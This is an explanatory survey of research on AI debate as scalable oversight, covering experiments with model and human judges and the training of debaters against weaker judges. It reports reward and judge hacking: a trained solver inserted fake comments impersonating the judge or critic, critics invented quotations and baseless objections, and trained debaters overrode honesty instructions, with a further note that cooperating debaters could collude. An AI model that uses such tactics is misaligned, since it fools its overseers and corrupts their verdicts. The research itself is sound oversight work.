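The researchers used 976 programming problems, which they scored with hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

Accuracy would have been a misleading measure of the judges. If 74 out of 100 answers are right, a judge who approves everything is 74 per cent accurate but catches no errors. The researchers therefore calculated a score called F1 for each of the two possible verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect":

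F1 = 2 × (times the judge rightly gave the verdict) ÷ (times the judge gave it + times it was true).

The average of the two is called macro-F1. The judge that approves everything scores 148 ÷ 174, or 0.85, on "correct" and zero on "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.43. In the table below, the last column gives the gain from debate over consultancy, in hundredths of macro-F1, and the columns before it give the share of problems each model could solve alone.

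| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

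The first three gains are statistically significant, and the last two are indistinguishable from zero. The experiment could have missed a real gain of up to about 3 to 5 points in those two pairs.

Debate can help even when the debaters are much more capable than the judge. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, while its debaters could solve five in eight. Yet it misjudged only 8 per cent of their answers after a debate, compared with 19 per cent after a consultancy. It could check answers much better than it could produce them. A small gap doesn't guarantee a benefit, however. The larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair had almost the same gap, 8.5 and 8.7 points, but debate helped only the Qwen judge.

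Both of the largest gaps in the table are on grid puzzles, where the judge can test a proposed rule against the worked examples. That may make checking unusually easy, so the table doesn't show that large gaps are harmless in general. No pair had a gap that large on programming problems.

### Checking the critic

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference in benefit between the pairs to a "usable advantage", which requires the critic to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge to check the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. Being better at solving the problems isn't enough, since the debaters in the two pairs that didn't benefit solved more problems than their judges, but as critics were no better at spotting wrong answers.

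One programming problem required a tree, a branching diagram, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. The submitted program was wrong. Without a critic, the Qwen judge checked the program against the examples supplied with the problem and approved it. In the debate, the critic objected that the program accepted totals too small for any tree to have. The judge then made up its own test, using a tree with three points, whose total must be at least 5. It found that the program would accept an impossible total and rejected the program.

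The gpt-oss judge dealt differently with a program that printed 4 for an input of zero, when the right answer was 1. The critic pointed to this input but misreported what the program would print. The judge wrote out a table in which the program printed 1, which was impossible for that input, and approved the program with 99 per cent confidence.

To see how common this was, the researchers had another model, Claude Opus, review a sample of the judges' reasoning. In the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts, it found independent checking in 82 per cent after a consultancy but only 31 per cent after a debate. For the smallest Qwen judge, the figure fell from 67 to 53 per cent. The judges that benefited from debate did their own checking at least 88 per cent of the time in both conditions. But nobody compared these ratings with a person's, and the experiment covered only five pairs. The same two pairs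 also lacked both the critic's advantage and the judge's checking, so the experiment doesn't show which matters more, or whether both reflect weaker models.

Even a judge who checks claims may check the wrong one. Suppose Alice tells the bakery owner that the rent is fixed for five years. The owner looks this up, finds it is true and trusts Alice more, although the rent has nothing to do with who pays for the roof. If the owner has time to check only one claim, she needs to know which one would settle the dispute.

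In the three successful pairs, the judge ended up scoring within 3 points of the critic. A judge that always copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well. The judges' reasoning suggests that they did more than copy, but we can't tell from their scores whether they would have resisted a critic that tried to mislead them. Training gave these critics little incentive to do so, because the researchers did not train them to win.

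### A stronger judge and simpler instructions

Elasky and colleagues also replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pair with the same model as the debaters. The gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Debate hadn't become worse, but the stronger judge no longer needed it as much:

| Judge | Macro-F1 after consultancy | Macro-F1 after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.805 | 0.837 |

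With a good critic, the weaker judge did almost exactly as well as the stronger one. We would expect this if judges need only a fixed level of ability, at least for these programming problems.

Part of the original gain came from the wording of the judge's instructions, which told it to treat the first model's defence as biased and to construct its own test. Without a critic, these instructions made the weaker judge reject too many correct programs. When the researchers removed these and other cautions, the judge's score after consultancy rose to 0.774 and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points. They consider this the more reliable estimate for the pair. They didn't repeat the grid puzzles with simpler instructions, so the gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points may also come partly from the wording.

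Giving the judge a second consultant, who independently wrote and defended another answer, did not significantly help the larger Qwen pair and made the smaller pair worse. The benefit of debate therefore wasn't just the result of more computing. It came almost entirely from the critic's opening statement. When the researchers removed the later speeches, the successful judges gave the same verdict at least 94 per cent of the time. A single input can often expose a programming error, so there was little left to argue about. In the theory of debate, the later rounds are essential because they narrow a large dispute to a final sub-question, and these experiments hardly test that part of the theory.

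### People as judges

Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues tested both human and model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). Their human experiments included 507 people, who were not chosen for expertise in the subjects, and both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers and images of black holes.

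In a debate about supersonic aircraft, one side said the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The other side said the government had funded exploratory research and then dropped the idea as unworkable. Each participant chose the statement they thought was true and said how confident they were. They then read three rounds of arguments, with at most 100 words from each side per round, and answered again.

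Among the 92 of 507 people who took part in this version of the experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, or from 38 right answers to 53. Nineteen people switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. The increase is statistically significant even after a correction for the number of comparisons the researchers made (p = 0.028).

In the consultancy, 80 people heard from one system and could question it. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no real change, but their average confidence rose by 16 points on a 100-point scale. Confidence rose by only 10 points in the debate group, which had become more accurate. The consultancy therefore left people less aware of how likely they were to be wrong.

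The debate result is better evidence that people can correct mistakes than that they became good judges. They started below the 50 per cent that guessing would give, probably because the researchers had written the false statements to sound plausible. Tossing a coin for each question would get at least 53 out of 92 right about 9 per cent of the time. People who began with a false view of the subject, for instance that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, improved from 20 to 44 per cent correct after reading the debate, so they were still wrong more often than right.

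Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general subject. Their accuracy was 50.6 per cent on the question before the debate and 58.4 per cent on the one after it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 1.0 after correction). Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions, because this group finished with about the same accuracy as the main debate group. The comparison is too imprecise to support that, since the true difference between the groups could plausibly be anywhere from 15 percentage points in one direction to 13 in the other.

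The study builds on an experiment by Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025), who also sorted human and model judges by their prior beliefs. They used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people are more likely to have strong views. According to Carro and colleagues, people in that experiment gained less from debate, though they were also more accurate to begin with. This fits the idea that debate helps most when people have weak opinions and a lot to learn, but the experiments differ in too many ways to confirm it.

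### Combining several judges

Carro and colleagues obtained their best results with people by combining verdicts. After collecting individual answers, they put people who had read the same debate into groups of three, whose members never met, and counted the majority's answer. Group accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. When they gave more weight to confident people, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Both increases are significant, but the two methods' final results differ by only two of the 72 groups.

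After a debate, people's confidence was a fairly useful guide to whether they were right. In a larger pool of people who had read a debate, 61 per cent of all answers were right, compared with 74 per cent of those given with a confidence of at least 75. A developer could therefore use only the confident verdicts. This may not work everywhere, since in the consultancy confidence rose without any gain in accuracy.

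People's accuracy rose from 52 to 63 per cent after they read the debate. They then discussed it with one another before giving a final answer, but did no better, with an accuracy of 62 per cent.

### Why the model judges did worse

Debate had mixed effects on the model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall was not quite significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no significant change.

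The people and models in the study didn't start with the same knowledge, which complicates the contrast its title suggests. Most of the models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so their accuracy had little room to rise and more room to fall. To make the test more comparable, Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold a false view of the general subject and others to hold a true one. Average accuracy then started at around 50 per cent. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by about 10 points and GPT-4o's by 7, while the other proprietary models hardly changed. The researchers acknowledge that following these instructions may conflict with following the evidence, so a model's failure to change its answer may not show much about its judgement.

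Carro and colleagues also point out that their results resemble those of Kenton and colleagues, who found that debate worked best for model judges that were weaker than the debaters but not too weak. The human judges don't fit this pattern easily, because they benefited from debate even though the gap between them and the debaters was presumably the largest. But Carro and colleagues inferred the gaps from general benchmarks and did not report how many of the questions the debaters could answer themselves, so the capability gap on this task is unknown. Much of the gap was also in knowledge of particular facts. A person who has never heard of Concorde lacks information, much like a judge who can't see the passage, and may be able to follow the argument once given that information.

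### Letting the experts settle their disagreement

A weak judge might do better if she didn't have to pick a winner. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried a method based on human mediation. Two expert models answer a question separately, and if they disagree, they go through these steps:

1. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the disputed premise or step that the disagreement depends on.
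2. Each reconsiders how confident it is, then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
3. They stop when they agree or after five turns.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and answers the question.

In the debate they used for comparison, each expert had to defend its first answer to the end. The researchers tested both methods on 620 difficult exam questions on which exactly one of the two experts had been right. They used two pairs of experts and two weak model judges, and averaged the results:

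| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultancies | 57.0% |
| Cooperative resolution | 62.1% |
| Better expert alone | 64.6% |

Exactly one of the two experts was right on each question, so a judge who chose between their answers by tossing a coin would have scored 50 per cent. On average, these weak judges did no better than that after a debate. Cooperation produced clearly better results, but it still didn't beat always taking the better expert's first answer.

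In a further comparison, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges, while debate was better by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. This comparison used only one pair of experts, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

The judge played a very small part in the cooperative method. The experts agreed in at least 96 per cent of cases, and one of the weak judges, GPT-4o-mini, then accepted their answer in 605 cases out of 607. The method therefore suits weak judges, who have little chance to spoil an answer the experts have already settled, but it also means that nobody is really overseeing the experts. If both settle on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge will almost certainly accept it. On the hardest set of questions, judges reached the right answer only about 38 per cent of the time when GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet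 4 cooperated, compared with about 57 per cent when the same judges read the two experts' separate arguments.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest. It makes sense to let honest experts settle the matter together, just as a patient might ask two doctors to confer before advising her. But debate is meant to work even when one side is lying, and their experiment doesn't test which method would be better in that case.

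### Questions with an answer key

Researchers can score a judge only on questions whose answers they can check some other way. This excludes the cases where oversight would matter most, in which no expert could check the judge's verdict. It also favours small tasks. Three turns of 100 words leave little room for an obfuscated argument, and a contest program is much shorter than a large change to real software. In all three of the 2026 experiments, the debaters followed written instructions and had not been trained to persuade the judge. Training could make them more useful critics or more skilful deceivers.

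Answer keys can be wrong too. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako with a programming benchmark called BigCodeBench, debate appeared to make judges much worse. They approved 90 per cent of the answers that the benchmark counted as wrong, compared with 30 per cent when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced this to errors in the benchmark. One task asked for a list of the dates from a start date to an end date, including both. For 1 to 10 January that is ten dates, but the benchmark's test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the benchmark counted the judge's approval as a mistake. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

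Elasky and colleagues also tried debates on mathematics problems but left them out of their main results, because the final answer was a poor guide to how well anyone had checked the reasoning. In one debate, the solution depended on a claim that a certain sequence was the best possible. The critic accepted this claim without proof and went on to check the arithmetic. The final number was right, so a judge who approved the solution would have received full marks even though nobody had checked the claim.

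## What happens when systems are trained to win a weaker judge's approval?

Most debaters in the experiments so far had only followed written instructions. Training them to win is a harder test of the judge, because a system in training produces many answers and learns to give more of whatever the judge rewards, including what the judge rewards by mistake.

Suppose a system solves 70 of 100 mathematics problems, and its judge approves 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. The judge approves 69 answers, and 87 of its 100 verdicts are correct. But nobody has noticed that it approves 95 per cent of answers ending with "I have verified every step", whether they are right or wrong. Hardly any answers contain these words before training, so a test of the judge would probably miss the problem.

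The judge would approve 76 of the system's answers if training taught it enough mathematics to solve 80 problems, but 95 if training taught it only to add the sentence. Adding the sentence is also easier to learn, because the same sentence works on every problem. Once the system always adds it, only 68 of the judge's 100 verdicts are correct, although the judge hasn't changed.

Reward hacking occurs when a system raises its training score without doing the intended task better. Judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits a judge's systematic errors. In a debate, Bob can point out that Alice's sentence proves nothing. But Bob is training against the same judge, so he may also learn to exploit the judge's errors.

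### Debaters who learned to quote

An attempt to train debaters in 2023 did not make judges significantly more accurate. The first success was *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), which trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to argue about short stories. One copy of the model defended the right answer to a multiple-choice question, and another defended the most tempting wrong answer. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted.

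Training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. A consultant trained to persuade the same judge without an opponent became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the stories as before, while the consultant became repetitive. To see whether these habits would persuade other judges, the researchers also tested both systems with GPT-4o, a judge neither had trained against.

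Arnesen and colleagues found that the debaters that won most often with the first judge also won most often with GPT-4o as the judge (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had partly learned the quirks of the first judge.

The judge in this experiment could follow the argument but did not have the text. Letting debaters reply to each other made little difference. The judge was right 77 per cent of the time after a debate, and 75 per cent of the time after reading speeches by two consultants who had not seen each other's.

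### A judge that the system outgrows

In August 2026 a team at Google DeepMind published a test in which the judge could see everything except the debaters' private reasoning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they never updated. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts replace people's.) Each round of training went like this:

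1. Alice writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads it and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If she gets six votes out of eight, she receives 0.75 and he receives 0.25.

The same model plays both parts and learns from both. For comparison, the researchers trained Alice with the same judge but no Bob. They also trained her with the true answers as the reward, to estimate how well she could do with a perfect judge. In the other versions, they used the true answers only to measure the results.

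They tracked the quality of the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let w be the number of right answers the judge approves, x the wrong answers it approves, y the right answers it rejects and z the wrong answers it rejects. Then

coefficient = (w × z − x × y) ÷ √((w + x)(w + y)(z + x)(z + y)).

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The imaginary judge at the start of this section approved 63 right answers and 6 wrong ones, and rejected 7 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so it scores about 0.69. After the system learns its sentence, the judge approves right and wrong answers equally often and scores 0. Its accuracy would still be 68 per cent, so accuracy alone would not reveal that its verdicts had become useless. Kenton and colleagues counted a fall in this coefficient as reward hacking.

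Without Bob, the coefficient fell steadily. The judge approved more and more of Alice's answers, while her accuracy rose, peaked and then declined. With Bob, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. These were the peaks on validation problems, which the researchers had kept out of training:

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
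| Judge, no opponent | 72.6% |
| Judge, after a debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Using the unrounded figures, the share of the gap that debate recovered was

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 45%.

This percentage could easily have been different, because the researchers did only one training run with the true answers. It would have been 37 per cent if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57 per cent if it had peaked one point lower. The researchers calculate a 99.9 per cent probability that debate peaks higher than the other method that uses the judge, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

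The decline after the peak matters more than the two-point gain. A developer with an answer key could stop training Alice at 72.6 per cent and lose little. But the tasks where people need a judge have no answer key, so the developer sees the judge's approval keep rising and has no sign that the answers are getting worse.

The judge, working alone, solved 66.7 per cent of the validation problems. Alice started slightly below that and soon passed it, so a judge can train a system to outperform the judge. Alice did this even without Bob, so debate wasn't necessary, but it kept the judge useful for longer after Alice had overtaken it. However, the final gap was only eight points, on problems the judge could often solve itself.

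### What Alice and Bob learned

When trained without an opponent, Alice learned to add fake comments to her solutions, written as if by the judge or Bob. About 90 per cent of her solutions contained them when training was 30 per cent complete, and almost all did by 60 per cent. She also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

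With Bob present, Alice didn't develop the impersonation trick, although she still took shortcuts. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped or failed to justify. He also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, for example by asking whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

Tricks also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematics did. Alice scored much better on her training problems than on new ones when the reward came from true answers, but the gap was much smaller when the reward came from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's errors may be similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could affect the system's behaviour on all problems.

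Training on the reward overrode the researchers' instructions. They had told Bob to be an "honest broker" who confirms correct solutions, which he often did early in training but rarely did later. They also told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she obeyed, sometimes writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. With training, she still reached about the same peak accuracy as she had without that instruction. The researchers say this is a mild test, because a learned tendency may be harder to remove than an instructed one.

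Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions from Alice led to faster hacking. Making her write in short, numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, lowered her peak accuracy and made the later decline worse. The researchers speculate that the format left the model less capacity for mathematics. Even so, small steps evidently don't protect a judge if nobody points out which step is wrong.

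### When the judge is weaker still

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then hardly solve the problems itself. Alice hacked it faster, and a single critique from Bob protected it less than before.

An extra round, in which Alice replied to Bob's critique, restored much of the accuracy she had lost with the weaker judge, bringing it close to the level reached with the normal judge and a shorter debate. Preliminary experiments with the normal judge had shown no benefit from the extra round. This supports the view that a judge can be far weaker than the debaters if a longer debate compensates for the weakness.

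The debates themselves were less encouraging. In front of the weakened judge, Bob routinely invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. In the extra round, Alice responded by writing in capital letters and making accusations. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it had after the shorter debate, and the researchers can't fully explain why debate helped.

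Another experiment shows how a judge can hold back a more capable critic. The critic, Bob, learned to classify fixed solutions correctly when the researchers rewarded it for doing so. When they then rewarded Bob only for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved slowly. Bob could tell which solutions were correct but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge too rarely changed its verdict or because its verdicts were too erratic to learn from.

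The judge also had a harder task than in the theory of debate, because it had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right rather than whether her reasoning was sound. Even if Bob exposes a bad step, the answer may still be right by luck, and the judge may have to solve the problem itself to find out.

### Why Bob had a word limit

All these results depend on limiting Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Without a limit, his critiques grew longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour whoever wrote more. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the experiment, that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. They suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find flaws to exploit unless something else in the training prevents it.

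Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes, so he can adapt his attack to it, while she has to prepare for every attack he might make. Once he wins regardless of what she writes, her reward no longer depends on whether she is right, so she can't learn anything useful from it.

The limit keeps Bob from overwhelming the judge, but it may also keep him from explaining a subtle mistake. He can point out a sign error in 50 words, but he might not be able to explain a flaw in the overall strategy of a long proof, and the judge would then approve the proof. The longest limit the researchers tried was 150 words, and at that length Bob was already using bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate.

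Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate some of this behaviour because they intend to keep only Alice's first answer after training. They compare Bob to a lawyer who argues his side as strongly as he can, and they accept that Bob may lie. Their plan still requires competent people, but to write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules rather than to judge individual answers. In this experiment, the researchers could see that a rule worked because they had the true answers. On a task without an answer key, they might notice that Bob was winning suspiciously often, but it would be harder to tell whether a word limit had helped Alice or only made her look better.

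### A judge that gets worse while the answers get better

In concurrent work, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. The proposed solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with harsh, baseless objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In longer debates, the critic sometimes agreed with a solution at first, then denounced it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

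Answers can improve while the judge gets worse, because a judge can be much too harsh and still reward right answers more often than wrong ones. If it rejects 60 per cent of right answers and 90 per cent of wrong ones, a right answer is still four times as likely to earn a reward. Training would stop working only if the critic became equally good at getting right and wrong answers rejected.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies largely to how hard the problems were. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of its problems, and its solutions were already easy to judge, so the researchers had restricted its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and they adjusted all of the model's parameters. Easy problems may encourage dishonest criticism because they leave few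 errors for an honest critic to find. If 70 solutions out of 100 are right, a critic can win 30 debates honestly, but if 95 are right, it can win only five that way and can win more only by getting correct solutions rejected.

The word limits are probably also part of the explanation, since Kenton and colleagues' own critics took over the debate when there were no limits. Wells and colleagues blamed their critic's behaviour on its having the last word and no incentive to be honest. But Bob also had the last word in the main DeepMind experiment, so having the last word can't be the whole explanation. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

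### Does the critic need training at all?

Training runs are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dewi Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by selecting among outputs a model had already written. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored each solution alongside each of its critiques. Picking the highest-scoring of ten solutions shows what training would favour, without changing the model. They could also pick the most damaging critiques, which let them optimise solutions and critiques separately.

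On programming problems without a critic, choosing the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy, a small-scale example of judge hacking. Adding a critic reversed this. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no further difference. A rebuttal from the proposer helped on programming and grid puzzles but hurt on formal proofs in Lean.

These results seem to conflict with the DeepMind experiment, where an untrained critic did no better than no critic in preliminary tests. But real training can lead a system to a trick that works on every problem, while selecting among ten answers to one problem can't. The trained critic may be needed only against such tricks. Arcadia Alignment also used just 28 problems in its main experiment, and its researchers say they can't rule out a small benefit from stronger critics.

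In one example, the judge reached the right verdict for a bad reason. A program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. In the simplest test, a centre with two outer points attached, the formula gives 6. An ordinary critic also calculated 6 and concluded that the formula had passed, which left the judge undecided. The most damaging critic claimed that the right number was 4, and the judge rejected the program. The right number is 5, because the first step from the centre always reaches an outer point, and getting from there to the other takes four more steps on average. The program was wrong, but the critic's arithmetic was wrong too, and the judge had evidently not checked it. Selecting critiques by the judge's verdict favoured this one because it was decisive, and would have done so even if the program had been correct.

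### How much damage can a few wrong verdicts do?

A proof that honesty is the best strategy in a debate doesn't guarantee that models will learn that strategy in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two models to play the prover and the estimator in prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. This is weak evidence against the protocol, because the models had only a billion parameters each and may not have been able to play it well.

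*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) models how two debaters learn over a long series of questions. For each question, one debater proposes an answer, the two exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters don't know in advance how the judge decides and are never told the true answers, so they have to learn from the verdicts alone.

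Lechner and colleagues study learners whose judge gives k wrong verdicts. They describe a method that gives at most 16 × d × k wrong answers on average, where d is the largest number of wrong answers that the best possible learner could be forced to give if the judge were faultless. They also prove that, for some classes of problem, every learner can be made to give a number of wrong answers proportional to d × k, so no method can improve the general bound by more than a constant factor.

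In ordinary learning, where the learner does see the answers, errors in the feedback do far less harm. Suppose there are 10,000 questions, the judge is wrong about 1 per cent of them (k = 100), and d is 20. Leaving out constant factors, an ordinary learner of similar difficulty would make about

k + √(k × d) + d = 100 + 45 + 20 = 165 mistakes,

or fewer than 2 per cent. A learner that depends on debate could make 2,000, or 20 per cent. A judge who is right 99 times in 100 may therefore not be good enough to train a system that is right 99 times in 100.

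These are worst cases built from artificial problems, and they don't predict the results of a real training run. Real errors may do less harm if they are scattered at random. But a system that searches for its judge's errors will trigger them more often than random answers would, so random spot checks before training would overstate the judge's reliability.

Lechner and colleagues also found that a debater's goal can affect whether wrong answers get corrected. In their simplest example, the same question comes up repeatedly, and Alice opens with one of two answers and one of two arguments. One argument settles the matter, but after the other, the judge accepts whatever Bob replies. Bob can't beat some of Alice's openings, so if he cares only about how often he might lose in the worst case, all his strategies look equally bad and he has no reason to oppose her. If he always agrees, then one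 time in four Alice starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, wins, and keeps giving that answer. If he is instead penalized only for losses he could have avoided, he attacks every answer, and Alice gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average before she finds the right one.

In another constructed example, even with that better goal, opposed debaters may get half of all questions wrong however long they continue, while debaters who work together make at most one mistake. Cooperating debaters can choose their arguments to find out how the judge decides, instead of to win.

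Lechner and colleagues conclude that developers should look more closely at training with cooperating systems. But their cooperating debaters share the goal of giving as few wrong answers as possible, which developers can't reward directly without an answer key. If developers instead reward both debaters for the judge's approval, the two will have a common interest in fooling the judge, and neither will gain by exposing the other.

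## Which human errors remain when both debaters argue better than the judge?

The debaters in these training experiments exploited the errors of model judges. Human judges make errors too, and the harm depends on whether those errors are random or systematic. A random error is one the judge might not repeat if she saw the same debate again, such as skipping a line because she was tired. A systematic error is one that she and most people like her make in the same direction every time they face the same kind of question.

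Repetition removes random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose each judge is right 60 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers, and a panel of them decides by majority:

| Number of judges | Majority is right, if errors are independent | Majority is right, if everyone makes the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 60% |
| 25 | 85% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 60% |

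Real panels fall somewhere in between. Suppose a common misconception affects one question in five, and only 10 per cent of judges get those questions right, while 72.5 per cent get the others right. The average judge is still right 60 per cent of the time. The majority vote of a very large panel will be right on 80 per cent of questions, and adding more judges cannot raise that figure. Its majorities will also be largest where it is wrong, at about 90 to 10 for the wrong answer on questions affected by the misconception and about 73 to 27 for the right answer on the rest. Anyone who took a large majority as a sign of reliability would trust the wrong verdicts most.

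*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for the random part. If K judges are each wrong with probability ε, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then the variance of the panel's error is

(1 ÷ K) × ε × (1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1) × ρ].

Averaging the verdicts of a hundred judges cuts the variance to a hundredth of one judge's if their errors are uncorrelated. If the errors have a correlation of only 0.2, the hundred judges do about as well as five independent ones, and adding more hardly helps. The best models in the study shared most of their mistakes, and the most accurate of ten three-model panels beat the best single model by 0.06 percentage points.

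Training averages over many verdicts in much the same way, so random errors only slow it down. But if a misconception makes judges prefer the wrong answer to some kind of question, more training reinforces that answer.

### Four rhetorical devices

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, looked for systematic errors by changing how a debater argued. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In one, a school's quarterback disappears. His mother says she realised he was missing when she found his packed lunch on the kitchen counter, but the lunch is in his locker at school, and she has locked him in the TV room. One AI debater accused the mother, and the other accused the quarterback of staging his own disappearance. The judges, who had not read the story, read three speeches from each side and chose a culprit.

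The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches to use one of four devices: anchoring (people's tendency to cling to whatever they heard first), added length, professional-sounding jargon, or fallacies such as presenting two possibilities as the only ones. The side using the device accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. There were 68 debates, including four with no device, and 369 people each judged one.

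Together, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.9 to 14.2. In an otherwise evenly balanced debate, the side with the device wins about 59 per cent of the time, so moving the device to the other side changes each side's chance of winning by about 17 points. The estimates for single devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length. None was statistically significant, and the experiment doesn't show which device works best.

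The researchers also tested each altered debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side with the device and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate what a debater would gain from adding jargon at random. They may understate what a trained debater would gain, because training also selects for whatever moves the judge, and does so from far more attempts. But the researchers told the debaters to use the devices, so the experiment doesn't show whether debaters would discover them through training.

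A bigger weakness is that the researchers added the device without changing the opponent's speeches. The opponent argued its own case but never pointed out that the jargon was empty or that there was a third possibility. Debate relies on the opponent to point out such flaws. The experiment shows that people fall for devices nobody challenges, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

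Only 30 per cent of participants could say afterwards which side had used a device. Those who could had voted for that side 48 per cent of the time, while the rest had voted for it 63 per cent of the time. Noticing the device may have protected them, but they were asked after they had voted, and people may find the side they rejected more manipulative.

Judges did little better than chance overall. They were right 63 per cent of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story. That debater always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the second pair may just have been harder.

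People who cited physical evidence, such as the lunch, to explain their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who gave other reasons. Directing judges to physical evidence might help, but nobody has tested this yet in these debates.

### Research that made people surer

A judge who distrusts rhetoric can research the question herself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Confirmation Bias*, giving 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave a probability for each of two answers, read an answer from GPT-4 and revised their probabilities. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving their final view. They knew that the AI system was usually, but not always, right. Its actual accuracy was 75 per cent.

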